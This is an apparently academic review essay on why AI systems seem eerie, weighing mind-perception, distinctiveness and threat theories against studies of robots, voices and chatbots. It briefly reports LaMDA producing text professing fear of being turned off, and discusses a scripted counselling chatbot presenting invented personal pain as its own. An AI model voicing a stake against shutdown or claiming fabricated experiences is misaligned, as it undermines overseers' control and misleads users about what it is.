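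Perceptual mismatch may also apply to text and speech, which have several features that can conflict, though this is an extrapolation from faces and bodies. A heartfelt letter of condolence that arrives two seconds after the request combines human content with inhuman speed. A voice may have a natural tone and a mechanical rhythm. If the explanation extends this far, making one feature more humanlike can make a system eerier, and a plainer voice might suit a system whose answers are obviously machine-made. An experiment could test this by varying tone, timing and wording separately and comparing systems that are equally humanlike on average.

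Deviation sensitivity makes the most definite predictions, because almost every adult is an expert listener and reader. Studies of voices support it directly. When Diel and Lewis compared only ordinary and synthetic voices, including products from IBM, Microsoft and Google, uncanniness fell steadily as the voices became more humanlike. Earlier studies of voices heard on their own had found the same. The valley appeared only when they included distorted and disordered voices. A synthetic voice should therefore sound eerie only when it malfunctions, and more so the better it usually sounds. The clip of the avatar Emma breaking down fits this prediction.

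The theory has less support for chatbot text than Diel's result suggests. He found that a disturbed arrangement of letters was uncanny, but a chatbot prints ordinary letters in an ordinary font. Its oddities are in what it says, and the ambiguous words and sentences in his experiments did not explain the uncanny feeling. A chatbot that repeats itself or answers a question the user didn't ask may be eerie, but it would take new experiments to show this.

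None of the three explanations easily accounts for Mark Hachman's reaction to the voice system Maya. He knew it was software, so he did not have to work out whether it was human, and he was bothered by how much it sounded like a person he had known. The only mismatch was between the voice and his knowledge that nobody was there.

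## Eeriness from the belief that a machine has a mind

Hachman's reaction to Maya may have come from the impression that Maya had a mind. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that machines unnerve people when they seem able to feel. If so, a machine can be eerie without a face or body. Gray and Wegner suggested that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might unnerve people.

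### Agency and experience

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. In 2007 Gray, Wegner and a colleague found that people judge minds along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and exert self-control. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger or fear. People credit an ordinary adult with both. *Robots with Display Screens* reports that people in that survey gave a robot a moderate score for agency and a very low one for experience.

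Gray and Wegner's argument has four steps:

1. People regard feeling as essential to human beings and as something that machines lack by nature.
2. A humanlike face, especially eyes that convey emotion, suggests that a machine can feel.
3. This clashes with what people expect of machines.
4. A clash with a deep-rooted expectation makes people uneasy.

Agency in a machine should be less unsettling, because people are used to machines that do things. By the same argument, a person who cannot feel should also be unnerving, because people expect other human beings to feel. Such a person would be much like the philosopher's zombie, an otherwise normal human being with no conscious experience.

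In the first of three experiments, Gray and Wegner showed 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw its face, and others saw it from behind, with only the wiring visible. Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and how capable they thought the robot was of feeling pain and fear, planning actions and controlling itself.

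Seeing Kaspar's face raised unease from 1.32 to 1.77, or about 0.65 standard deviations. It also raised perceived experience from 1.30 to 1.71 and left perceived agency about the same. People who credited Kaspar with more experience felt more uneasy, while perceived agency made no difference. But Gray and Wegner acknowledged that these links are correlations. People may credit Kaspar with feelings because its face creeps them out.

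The other two experiments therefore varied the character's mind directly, using only written descriptions and, in the third, a man's picture. In the second, 45 people read about an imaginary supercomputer that was either simply very powerful, able to plan ahead and control itself, or able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In the third, 44 people read about a man who was normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. The table gives the participants' average unease on the same five-point scale.

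| Described as | Ordinary | With unusual agency | With unusual experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer | 1.22 | 1.36 (can plan) | 3.27 (can feel) |
| A man | 1.88 | 1.98 (cannot plan) | 2.88 (cannot feel) |

The pattern matches Gray and Wegner's prediction, but the effect for the computer is suspiciously large. The gap between the computer described as having feelings and the ordinary one is more than four standard deviations, while the pooled effect for near-human figures in general is about one. If a questionnaire describes a computer that feels hunger and fear and then asks readers whether they are unnerved, many will guess which answer is expected. Each group also had only about 15 people.

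The effect for the unfeeling man is smaller than the published figure. Gray and Wegner report that the descriptions explained 49 per cent of the variance in unease. The share follows from the test statistic F and its two degrees of freedom:

η² = (df₁ × F) / (df₁ × F + df₂) = (2 × 6.50) / (2 × 6.50 + 41) = 0.24

That is 24 per cent, about half the printed figure, though still a large effect.

One of Gray and Wegner's checks also weakens the first step of their argument. They asked 28 online workers how well words such as "hunger" and "self-control" describe typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher than computers, and the gap was as large for agency words as for experience words. If people expect a computer to lack self-control as firmly as they expect it to lack hunger, a self-controlled computer should disturb them as much as a hungry one. Gray and Wegner answer that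 people's explicit ratings differ from their intuitions, and cite a follow-up in which people associated "human mind" more strongly with feeling than with planning. They also suggest that one reason agency does not unnerve people is that some machines already have it. If so, the unease at machines that seem to feel might fade as people meet more of them.

### Feeling machines on screen and on paper

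Researchers now call this reaction the uncanny valley of mind, after Stein and Ohler's (2017) *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*. The study introduced participants to empathic characters in virtual reality. Some participants believed that humans controlled the characters, and others believed that the characters were autonomous AIs. The second group found the characters eerier, although both groups rated them as equally humanlike and attractive. Because the groups differed only in what they believed, ambiguity, mismatched features and deviation from the normal cannot explain the difference in eeriness.

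*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which people read short descriptions of a new generation of robots. Robots described as able to feel seemed eerier to them than robots able to plan and control themselves, which in turn seemed eerier than robots that were mere tools. On this last point the results differ from those of Gray and Wegner, who found no significant unease at a computer that could plan, but who had about 15 people in each group and could easily have missed a modest effect.

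Yam et al. (2021) did the opposite and took away humanoid robots' apparent capacity for feeling. People then found the robots less uncanny, and the drop in perceived feelings accounted for the change.

The word "valley" does not fit these results well. In Appel and colleagues' experiments, eeriness rose at each step from robots that were tools, to robots that could plan, to robots that could feel. A valley would require eeriness to fall again as the machine's mind came closer to a human one, but none of their robots came that close. Grundke et al. (2024) note the same gap in research on robots' looks.

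A perceived mind can also make people treat a machine better. *Robots with Display Screens* found that a robot with a more humanlike face on its screen seemed to have more mind and a better personality. The review *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes a laboratory study in which a robot brought food to 48 people while they watched a film, then asked them for help tidying the room. Those who credited the robot with more agency helped it more quickly. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people who played games for money with bots gave more to bots that seemed able to feel and put more trust in bots that seemed able to plan. None of these results measures eeriness, and people may give money to something that also unsettles them. But the results make it unlikely that people are simply repelled by a machine that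 seems to have a mind.

### When people can see the machine

In 2024 MacDorman tested Gray and Wegner's explanation with a meta-regression, which pools many results to find which features of the studies go with larger effects. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) summarizes his findings. Physical appearance often affected eeriness more than the belief that a machine could feel did. Describing a machine as able to feel made a negligible difference when participants also judged a physical machine or an image. MacDorman still expected mind perception to matter for AI without a body, and to matter more as AI advances.

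In *Matter Over Mind*, Ratajczyk and three colleagues compared appearance and mind in one experiment. In a virtual café, 116 people in Poland played the guessing game "20 questions" against a character that looked like either a human or a robot with a red light for a mouth. Some believed their opponent was another participant, and others believed it was an AI. The second group first read a mock newspaper article about AI systems with "a surprising level of empathy". In fact, for both groups, an experimenter chose all the opponent's remarks from the same 46 recordings, including "I feel it will be difficult" and "I'm glad I managed".

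The robot was slightly eerier than the human figure. Whether people thought they were playing an AI or a person made no significant difference to eeriness. Ratajczyk concludes that visual features matter more than the mind people attribute to a figure, and that this contradicts Gray and Wegner.

The experiment was too small to show whether the robot's looks or the supposed opponent had the larger effect. Partial eta squared (η²), the usual effect size for such tests, converts roughly to standard deviations by the formula d = 2√(η² / (1 − η²)). The robot's looks had an η² of 0.034, or about 0.4 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional 0.05 limit. The F value for the supposed opponent implies an η² of about 0.008, or 0.2 standard deviations. With some 58 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about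 0.5 standard deviations or more.

The design also leaves out the comparison central to Gray and Wegner's theory. There was no unfeeling AI, so nobody can tell whether the talk of empathy made the AI eerier. The researchers checked whether participants believed the story about who was playing, but not whether they thought the AI could feel.

Ratajczyk did find that people's beliefs changed other reactions. Their hearts beat faster when they thought they were playing a person, which he attributes to greater involvement in a competitive game. They also preferred an AI that looked like a robot and a person who looked human to the mismatched combinations. The preference was small, and no two groups differed significantly, but it suggests that people want a machine's appearance to match the mind they think is behind it.

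The table compares the four studies.

| Study | What participants had in front of them | What the researchers varied | Effect on eeriness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Wegner, second experiment | A description of a computer | Feeling, planning or neither | Far higher for feeling |
| Appel and colleagues | Descriptions of robots | Feeling, planning or neither | Higher for planning, highest for feeling |
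| Stein and Ohler | Empathic characters in virtual reality | AI or human control | Higher for AI |
| Ratajczyk | A game opponent in virtual reality | AI or human control, robotic or human looks | Slightly higher for robotic looks, no clear effect of control |

Readers of a vignette have only the text to judge, so a sentence about a machine's feelings can determine their reaction. People looking at a robot can also judge its face, movements and voice, which may matter more than what an experimenter told them about it. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) is consistent with this. Researchers' framing of a robot and the robot's behavior changed how much mind people saw in it in a virtual setting, but not in a real one.

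This does not explain why Stein and Ohler's result differs from Ratajczyk's, since both studies used virtual reality and told people who controlled the characters. The results probably differ because Stein and Ohler's characters showed empathy, while Ratajczyk's asked whether an animal was an insect and said they were glad to have won. Such a remark is weak evidence of an inner life, whether it comes from a person or a computer.

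A text chatbot is more like the vignettes because it has no face to distract from the words. But the vignettes state as a fact that the machine feels, while a chatbot's users have to judge whether to believe what it writes.

### A threat to what makes people special

Stein and Ohler suggest that the unease arises because people regard empathy and social understanding as especially human, so a machine that shows them threatens human distinctiveness, the sense that people are different from everything else. In this account, a feeling machine not only contradicts what people expect of machines, as Gray and Wegner propose, but also threatens something people value about themselves.

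Feelings would then have no special status, and a machine that showed any ability people take pride in, such as reasoning or making art, would also cause unease. The unease should also depend on the viewer, and someone who sees nothing special about human beings should feel little of it.

Ratajczyk has some evidence for this second prediction. In another of his virtual café experiments, people met four characters ranging from plainly robotic to plainly human. The eeriest was moderately humanlike, and people who believed more strongly that human nature is unique found it eerier than others did. This belief made no such difference to how eerie they found the other three characters. Ratajczyk suggests that a figure close to the boundary threatens the category "human" in a way that an obvious robot does not. Strait and colleagues had found no link between disliking robots and finding them eerie,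 so people's views of humans may matter more than their views of robots.

The link is a correlation, and something else could explain both the belief and the feeling. Religiousness is an obvious candidate because it is strongly associated with belief in human uniqueness, although an earlier study that Ratajczyk cites found that it has no direct effect on eeriness. Ratajczyk also warns that some studies may have missed the uncanny valley because most experiments recruit students, who tend to be less religious than other people and may also think human beings less special.

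Gray and Wegner's unfeeling man is harder to explain with the distinctiveness account. He does not make any ability less distinctively human, yet people found him more unnerving than a man who could not plan. A defender of the account could say that he makes people seem more like machines, but by that reasoning almost anything odd about a person would count as a threat.

Machines that read minds are another awkward case. *Mind reading machines* reports two preregistered vignette experiments, with 335 and 536 people, in which participants found robots that detected a person's thoughts eerier than robots that detected emotions. The pattern was the opposite for a robot's own mind, where feelings were eerier than thoughts. The unease about mind reading looks more like dread of losing one's privacy than wounded human pride. Experiments that vary sentience and threat separately are better at distinguishing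 such worries from eeriness.

### A chatbot that talks about its feelings

In June 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. LaMDA had produced text professing a fear of being turned off, which it compared to dying. Jang and colleagues open their article with this case and the mixture of fascination and unease it caused. They wanted to know how much a machine can talk about its inner life before people stop liking it.

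They had 193 Korean university students hold a short counselling session with Cure, a scripted AI counsellor modelled on chatbots that run on large language models. Cure's picture was either a photograph of a woman or a faceless robotic device. The researchers also wrote three versions of what Cure told the students about academic stress, relationships and managing time. One gave plain facts. In another, Cure recounted a painful experience that someone had described to it in its counselling work. In the third, Cure presented the same experience as its own and talked about how it had hurt. Students then rated how close they felt to Cure, on a scale from 1 to 7:

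| Cure's picture | Plain facts | Someone else's painful experience | Its own painful experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless robotic device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

When Cure had the robotic picture, students felt closer to it when it told another person's story, but closeness fell back when it claimed the pain as its own. With the photograph, the more Cure disclosed, the closer students felt. Trust followed a similar but weaker pattern. The students did not find any version inappropriate, so inappropriateness does not explain the drop in closeness.

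Jang and colleagues explain the drop with Gray and Wegner's theory, on which a strong claim to feelings conflicts with the belief that machines have none. But they did not measure eeriness, and another of their results fits that explanation poorly. Students also rated how natural, conscious and lifelike Cure seemed. With the robotic picture, this rating fell from 4.24 to 3.26 when Cure claimed the pain as its own. If the students had been unnerved because Cure seemed able to feel, the rating should have gone up. It seems more likely that they did not believe Cure. A counselling program could truthfully report what a client had said, but its own heartbreak was plainly invented. The photograph may have made the invention easier to accept.

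The experiment also has two weaknesses. First, the researchers removed 21 people from the group that saw the robotic picture and heard someone else's story, because unusually many responses had arrived there in a short time and looked different from the rest. That left 31 people in the group whose high ratings create the peak. Second, most of the effects shrank by about half or more once the researchers adjusted for how much mind each student had attributed to AI counsellors beforehand. The adjustment should have changed little if random assignment had made the groups alike, so they probably differed from the start.

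The ratings are only modest evidence that people attribute minds to conversational AI. Average scores for how natural, conscious and lifelike Cure seemed ran from 2.65 to 4.24, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. In a supplementary study, 41 adults read all three versions and rated how much Cure could feel. The averages were 3.24 for the plain facts, 3.78 for the story about someone else and 4.34 for Cure's own pain. A few first-person sentences raised the rating by about a point, though readers may have noticed what the researchers were comparing because they saw all three versions side by side.

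Such ratings do not show that people believe the machine has a mind. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) distinguishes perceiving particular mental capacities in a social robot from ascribing a mind to it, and examines how the two are related. A user might agree that a chatbot understands fear, in the sense of giving sensible replies about it, and still deny that it has a mind. Gray and Wegner's theory requires people to believe that the machine has a mind, or at least to have a passing impression that it does.

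Gray and Wegner left open whether exposure to sociable machines would change the eeriness, and a single session with Cure cannot answer that. Regular use could plausibly make the feeling fade in two ways. Users may come to think that machines can feel, so that a chatbot's emotional talk no longer contradicts their expectations. Or they may learn how readily a chatbot produces such talk and stop taking it as a sign of feeling. Vera, who exchanged declarations of love with her customised chatbot, seems closer to the first case. Many of Ratajczyk's participants were enthusiastic about new technology, and he suspects this helped keep their eeriness ratings low.

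### Living dolls and feeling computers

Gray and Wegner's theory is close to Freud's idea of surmounted beliefs. In both, a lifeless thing seems to have an inner life, which conflicts with an adult's view of the world. Both also suggest that small children will be less disturbed. *Creepiness creeps in* traces uncanny feelings about humanlike robots to something people acquire in childhood, which fits Freud's remark that children are not afraid of their dolls coming to life.

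Freud's account requires the child to believe that dolls are alive and later give up that belief, though it must survive somewhere in the adult. Gray and Wegner's account requires only that the child learn that machines do not feel. Windsor's objection to Freud, that someone who never believed in ghosts would still find one uncanny, therefore does not apply to Gray and Wegner.

Freud's theory implies that people who are convinced a machine can feel should be calm, but Gray and Wegner found that unease rose with perceived experience. Participants who read about a computer that could feel rated its capacity for experience at 4.53 out of 5 and were by far the most uneasy. But they were only accepting a questionnaire's description of an imaginary computer, and someone who has come to believe over two years that an AI companion loves her may react differently. A survey could settle the matter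 by asking long-term users how sure they are that the system feels anything. Freud's theory predicts the most unease among those who are undecided, and Gray and Wegner's predicts the most among those who are sure that it does.

The unfeeling man separates the two theories most clearly. Gray and Wegner can explain him in the same way as the feeling computer, because both violate people's expectations about who or what can feel. But his inability to feel pain does not revive a surmounted belief, because children do not start out thinking that other people feel nothing.

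## Whether eeriness is a separate feeling from fear of harm

Gray and Wegner's man who feels nothing may unnerve people simply because he might hurt them. Jentsch thought the uncanny feeling was different from concern for one's own safety, and he illustrated this with a story familiar from old travel books. A traveller in an ancient forest sits down on a tree trunk, and it begins to move. The traveller feels terror for as long as the cause of the movement is unknown. Once its regularity shows that the trunk is a giant snake, the traveller starts to worry about getting hurt instead.

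In this story, fear of harm begins when the uncanny feeling ends. If the trunk had only been rolling down a slope, the uncanny feeling would also have ended, but the traveller would have had nothing left to fear. However, the English translation uses "terror" for the first stage, and the story shows only that one state follows another. Someone who feels something heavy stir beneath him in a forest is probably frightened immediately, before he knows what to be frightened of. On that reading, he feels one fear throughout and learns what he is afraid of when he discovers the snake.

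### Fear, anxiety and dread

Windsor separates the uncanny from fear using a distinction from the psychologist Richard Lazarus. Lazarus held that fear responds to "an immediate, concrete, and overwhelming physical danger", while anxiety responds to an uncertain threat. Someone afraid of spiders might run from even a harmless one, but visitors to Madame Tussauds do not run from the waxworks. The figures make them uneasy, though they could not say what the danger is. Windsor therefore counts the uncanny as a kind of anxiety. He defines the uncanny as uncertainty about what is real, so he takes the threat to be to the person's grasp of reality.

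People who are afraid of spiders often know that the one in the bath can't hurt them, but they run anyway. Windsor does not pursue this point, but it shows that fear can persist even when people know its object is safe. So if a machine stayed eerie after its maker had proved it harmless, the eeriness might still be a kind of fear that evidence doesn't remove.

In *Tales of Dread*, Windsor (2019) applies the distinction to fiction. In a horror story, the audience learns that the monster exists, and the monster threatens the characters' bodies. In a tale of dread, such as Poe's "The Fall of the House of Usher", the audience stays unsure whether something impossible is happening. His main example is a scene from David Lynch's film *Lost Highway*. A pale man at a party tells Fred Madison that they have met before, at Fred's house, and that he is at the house right now. Fred calls home on the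 man's mobile phone, and the same man answers. Fred is amused at first, as if by a party trick, and then turns serious. Windsor interprets this change as the moment when the apparent impossibility becomes a threat to Fred's grasp of reality.

But Fred then angrily demands to know how the man got into his house, as anyone would ask a burglar. The scene is eerie because a man cannot be in two places at once, and alarming because a stranger seems to be in Fred's home. Neither Fred nor the audience could easily say how much of their unease comes from each. Windsor accepts that the genres blend. Some stories don't reveal the monster until late, so their audiences go through the same stages as the traveller on the log.

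The film philosopher Cynthia Freeland understands dread more broadly, as an ongoing fear of something deeply unnerving that the person does not understand well. Her example is the threat of anthrax in the post. Windsor replies that a story about anthrax would not, other things being equal, be a tale of dread, because tales of dread need something apparently supernatural. This follows from his definition, but the disagreement is partly about facts. If a person opening a suspicious envelope feels the same thing as a visitor looking at a waxwork, then uncertainty about danger is enough to produce the feeling, even when nothing seems impossible.

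Windsor's use of "anxiety" is also open to dispute. *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley* (MacDorman and Entezari, 2015) follows the psychologist Arne Öhman in defining anxiety as unresolved fear. The fear may be unresolved because the person is expecting the frightening thing, cannot avoid it, or is not conscious of it. By this definition, if the uncanny is a kind of anxiety, it is also a kind of fear.

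### Questionnaires for an eerie feeling

People do not clearly distinguish eeriness from fear of harm when they describe their reactions. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* quotes a YouTube comment on a video of a Japanese android, "This thing is what nightmares get nightmares from", as an example of discomfort with humanlike robots. The commenter presumably did not expect the robot to attack. Psychologists have therefore tried to write questionnaires that distinguish eeriness from similar feelings.

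Rachele Benjamin, working with Steven Heine at the University of British Columbia, came to the problem after years of failed experiments. In Vail's interview, *Rachele Benjamin on Measuring Uncanny Experiences* (2021), she says she had been trying to make people feel existential uncertainty in the laboratory but could not tell whether she had succeeded. She and her colleagues wrote questions based on translations of Freud and on ideas from robotics. Their scale has eight items about feeling unnerved. A separate set covers feeling disoriented, which they regard as a more distant effect of uncanny experiences.

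In the main test, people watched a video that was uncanny, disgusting, frightening or neutral. Those who saw the uncanny video felt more unnerved than those who saw any of the others. This is evidence of discriminant validity, which means that a scale doesn't just measure something it should be distinct from. If the scale's eight items had measured only how bad people felt, those who saw the disgusting and frightening videos should have scored just as high.

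The result depends on which videos the researchers compared. They chose one because they thought it uncanny, so the scores show at least that the questions match their choice. An uncanny video may also differ from a frightening one in how clear the danger is, so someone who thinks eeriness is fear of an unclear danger would predict the same scores. To tell the theories apart, the researchers would need a video in which the danger is uncertain but nothing seems impossible, such as a woman hearing footsteps behind her in an empty car park. If it unnerved viewers as much as the uncanny video did, uncertainty about danger would be enough to produce the effect.

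Discriminant validity cannot show that two feelings have separate causes. Coughing and sneezing are easy to tell apart, yet both clear the airways. Even if a questionnaire distinguished eeriness from fear perfectly, one system for detecting danger might still produce both.

The scale also detected how unnerved people felt because of the coronavirus pandemic in early 2020. Benjamin and Heine treat the pandemic as another source of uncanniness, and it did make ordinary streets and shops strange. But the virus was also killing people, and nobody yet knew how great the danger was. The finding therefore fits either theory, and makes it harder to claim that the scale leaves out worry about physical harm.

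Ho and MacDorman developed the other widely known instrument, in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, to measure eeriness separately from human likeness and attractiveness. Thirty people sorted 12 characters into groups and explained what mattered to them about each one. The characters were five computer animations, five robots (including a Roomba vacuum cleaner), and two real people. Ho and MacDorman used the answers to find new pairs of adjectives, then had 1,311 students rate the characters. The final eeriness index has nine pairs in two groups. The "eerie" group includes plain–weird and predictable–eerie, and the "spine-tingling" group includes boring–shocking and bland–uncanny.

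Eeriness hardly correlated with human likeness (0.04) or attractiveness (−0.06), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A character could therefore be eerie without being ugly. But this independence comes partly from how Ho and MacDorman chose their adjectives. They dropped the pair ordinary–creepy partly because characters that scored high on it also tended to look less attractive (−0.45) and less human (−0.31). Leaving out pairs with such correlations was bound to make the eeriness index look independent. Yet "creepy" is probably the word most people would use for the feeling, and its connection with ugliness and with looking less human may be real.

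Ho and MacDorman describe the uncanny valley's cold, eerie feelings as associated with fear, anxiety and disgust but not equivalent to them, yet they test eeriness only against human likeness and attractiveness, not fear. Some of their word pairs, such as predictable–thrilling, could also describe things that are exciting but not eerie. HRI Scale Database's *Uncanny Valley Effect* rates the questionnaire at 69 per cent for meeting 9 of 13 guidelines. Its reviewers call the definition ambiguous and object that the only test of validity compared the questionnaire's own parts with each other. A high score on the eeriness index shows that a robot struck people as weird and stirring, but not whether they were afraid of it.

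### Eeriness as an alarm

Mori thought eeriness was an instinct that protects people from nearby dangers, such as corpses, rather than distant ones, such as storms and floods. He did not say how this instinct would work, but later researchers have proposed several mechanisms.

The best developed explanation is pathogen avoidance. Diseases pass more easily between closely related creatures, so a defect in something that looks human should worry people more than the same defect in something that doesn't. This would explain why an android with a sickly complexion seems eerier than a toy robot with chipped paint. MacDorman and Entezari also mention mate selection, in which the defect is a sign of poor health in a possible partner.

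Both ideas rely more on disgust than the word "danger" suggests. Fear makes people flee an immediate threat to life, such as a bear, while disgust makes them avoid, or refuse to eat, things that might poison or infect them. The two emotions also differ in facial expression and brain activity. If eeriness comes mainly from disgust, it could be a defence against harm without being fear.

The pathogen-avoidance theory explains some findings about eeriness better than others. Listeners in Diel and Lewis's study found the voices of people with severe voice disorders uncanny, and a damaged voice can be a sign of illness. But Diel also found an uncanny valley for physical places, and a corridor with a door in its ceiling poses no risk of infection. Defenders of the theory could treat such cases as false alarms, or say that places and people are uncanny for different reasons, but either reply makes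 the theory harder to test.

Another proposal is that androids remind people of death. They can look like corpses, and an android's detached head suggests decapitation. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their mortality defend themselves by holding more firmly to their worldview. In 2005 MacDorman found that people who had seen an uncanny android did this, favouring those who supported their views and thinking less of those who attacked them.

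Benjamin has found a similar reaction but explains it differently. She told Vail that uncanny things can also lead people to affirm unrelated beliefs, because they disturb people's sense of how the world fits together. On her account, the reaction need not involve thoughts of death. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using something eerie that does not suggest death, such as that impossible corridor, and checking whether people think more about dying afterwards.

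Francis McAndrew and Sara Koehnke made the most direct case in 2016 that creepiness is a response to possible threat. They described it as anxiety about whether there is anything to fear, or about what exactly the threat is. A mugger with a knife is frightening, whereas a man who stands slightly too close and smiles at the wrong moments is creepy, because a person cannot tell whether to leave or be polite. *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* (Langer and König, 2018), which developed its scale with 882 American and German participants, similarly defines creepy situations as ones that cause unease and involve ambiguity. That ambiguity can be about how to behave or how to judge the situation, so it need not concern danger.

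Soldiers' reports support McAndrew and Koehnke. Soldiers describe feeling apprehension, suspense or creepiness while patrolling hostile ground before anything has happened, and they describe coming under fire quite differently. An ambush is dangerous but not impossible, so if soldiers and museum visitors mean the same thing by "creepy", the feeling does not require Windsor's apparent impossibility. They may well not mean the same thing, since people use the word loosely.

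If eeriness is an alarm for danger, it should often go off when there is none, because a traveller who mistakes a log for a snake loses very little, while missing a real snake may kill him. The eeriness of harmless waxworks is therefore poor evidence against the threat theories. Better evidence would be a strong eerie feeling in people who see no danger, even a vague one, but that is hard to establish because they may not know why they feel uneasy.

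### Monkeys, children and squeamish students

If eeriness is an inherited alarm, other animals may have it too. The main evidence was the 2009 experiment in which five monkeys looked least at a realistic artificial monkey face. MacDorman and Entezari cite it, along with a study of infants, to argue that the feeling has biological roots. Researchers tested monkeys again in 2022 and did not confirm the pattern. Looking times are also hard to interpret, because an animal may either look away from what frightens it or keep watching it. Jentsch described tame elephants that bolted from a carnival procession when they met the dragon Fafner spewing fire, but they had good reason to fear the fire itself.

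The evidence from children is stronger and fits an inherited alarm less well. *Creepiness creeps in* reports an experiment in which 240 people aged 3 to 18 saw either a machine-like robot or a very humanlike one. Those older than nine found the humanlike robot creepier, as adults do, but younger children did not. How creepy a robot seemed also depended on what kind of mind the children thought it had. An inherited reaction can appear late, as sexual attraction does, but a defence against corpses and disease that began at nine would miss the years when children are most vulnerable. The finding makes more sense if children have to learn what machines are supposed to be like before a machine can seem wrong.

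If eeriness were ordinary fear, anxious people should feel it most. MacDorman and Entezari gave 489 students personality questionnaires, then showed them videos of six figures, three of them androids. The students rated how eerie and how warm each figure seemed. The table gives the correlations between five of the measured traits and the average ratings of the androids.

| Trait | Correlation with eeriness | Correlation with warmth |
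|---|---|---|
| Discomfort at dealing with robots emotionally | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| Sensitivity to reminders of death and the body | 0.34 | −0.21 |
| Belief that human beings are unlike robots | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Anxiety | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| Religious fundamentalism | 0.12 | −0.24 |

Judging by the squared correlations, anxiety accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in eeriness ratings, and sensitivity to death and the body for about 12 per cent. When MacDorman and Entezari put all five traits into one statistical model, anxiety had practically no direct effect on eeriness, while sensitivity to death and the body still had one. They conclude that the uncanny valley is partly a biological defence that works through fear and disgust, and partly a product of learned beliefs about human uniqueness. The strongest correlation in the table is not very informative, because saying that talking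 with robots would not be relaxing is already close to calling an android eerie.

The link with death and the body may depend heavily on which androids the study used. Two of the three had the back of the skull open, with wires showing. The third, Aiko, protested as someone hurt her arm. The questionnaire asked students whether it would bother them to touch a dead body, see a human hand in a jar or watch someone take out a glass eye. People who say yes would probably dislike an open head on any figure, even an obvious dummy. The study would be much more convincing with intact androids.

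Particular fears may predict eeriness better than general anxiety does. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley*, found that people who were more afraid of clowns rated clowns, androids, and distorted faces and bodies as more uncanny. Sensitivity to disgust also predicted some of the ratings. The link with fear of clowns may not show that eeriness is tied to fear of harm, because a clown is a person with a distorted face, and fear of clowns may largely be the uncanny feeling itself. Fear of a plain physical danger, such as heights, would make a better test.

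### A machine that feels and a machine that acts alone

If eeriness and fear of harm are the same reaction, whatever makes a machine eerier should also make it seem more dangerous. In experiments by Gray and Wegner and by Appel and colleagues, machines that seemed able to feel made people more uneasy than machines that seemed able to plan. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments and asked participants about harm in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

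Their participants, adults in the United States, read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing sums. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed contented for a long time. Control groups read that Corion could do none of this. Everyone then rated their agreement with three statements about harm, for example that robots and AIs may harm future generations. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The last two rows are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

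| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | Not significant |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment that tested it. Sentience did so only in the second, where readers learned nothing about Corion's autonomy. They seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience, since those who read about a sentient Corion rated it 1.64 standard deviations more autonomous. When later experiments described both capacities, sentience no longer affected perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues explain the difference this way, and add that public attitudes may also have changed after ChatGPT appeared.

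The descriptions of sentience clearly changed how much readers thought the AI could feel. In the second experiment, they rated Corion's capacity to feel at 69 out of 100 when told it was sentient and at 6 when told it was not. The similar idea of a computer that feels hunger and fear had raised unease by about two points on Gray and Wegner's five-point scale. Here, describing an AI as sentient raised perceived harm by half a point out of seven in one experiment and had no detectable effect in two larger ones. It also made people somewhat more inclined to think that AIs deserve decent treatment, though one of the two measures in the second experiment fell just short of significance.

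Together, the experiments suggest that people are unnerved by a machine that feels and wary of one that acts on its own. But autonomy also contributes to eeriness, since Appel and colleagues found that robots able to plan were eerier than mere tools. Autonomy's effect on perceived harm is small, and was smallest in the largest experiment.

The questions also differed. Gray and Wegner asked people how a particular computer made them feel, while Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI in general might do harm, including to people not yet born. Mori would have called that a distant danger, which he thought eeriness does not guard against, so even his threat theory allows the two ratings to differ. The obvious next experiment would keep the descriptions of Corion and ask readers both how eerie they find it and whether they would feel safe alone with it.

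### Four machines

Eeriness and danger can occur in any combination, as these examples show.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Eerie** | The clip of the avatar Emma breaking into garbled screams | A cloned voice of a relative, with its rhythm slightly wrong, asking for money |
| **Not eerie** | A navigation app reading out directions | A flawless clone of the same voice, making the same request |

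Eeriness is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is. The two cloned voices show this most clearly, because the fraud is the same and only the quality of the copy differs. The flawless copy is more dangerous because it causes no unease, whereas the flawed one may make the listener uneasy enough to hang up.

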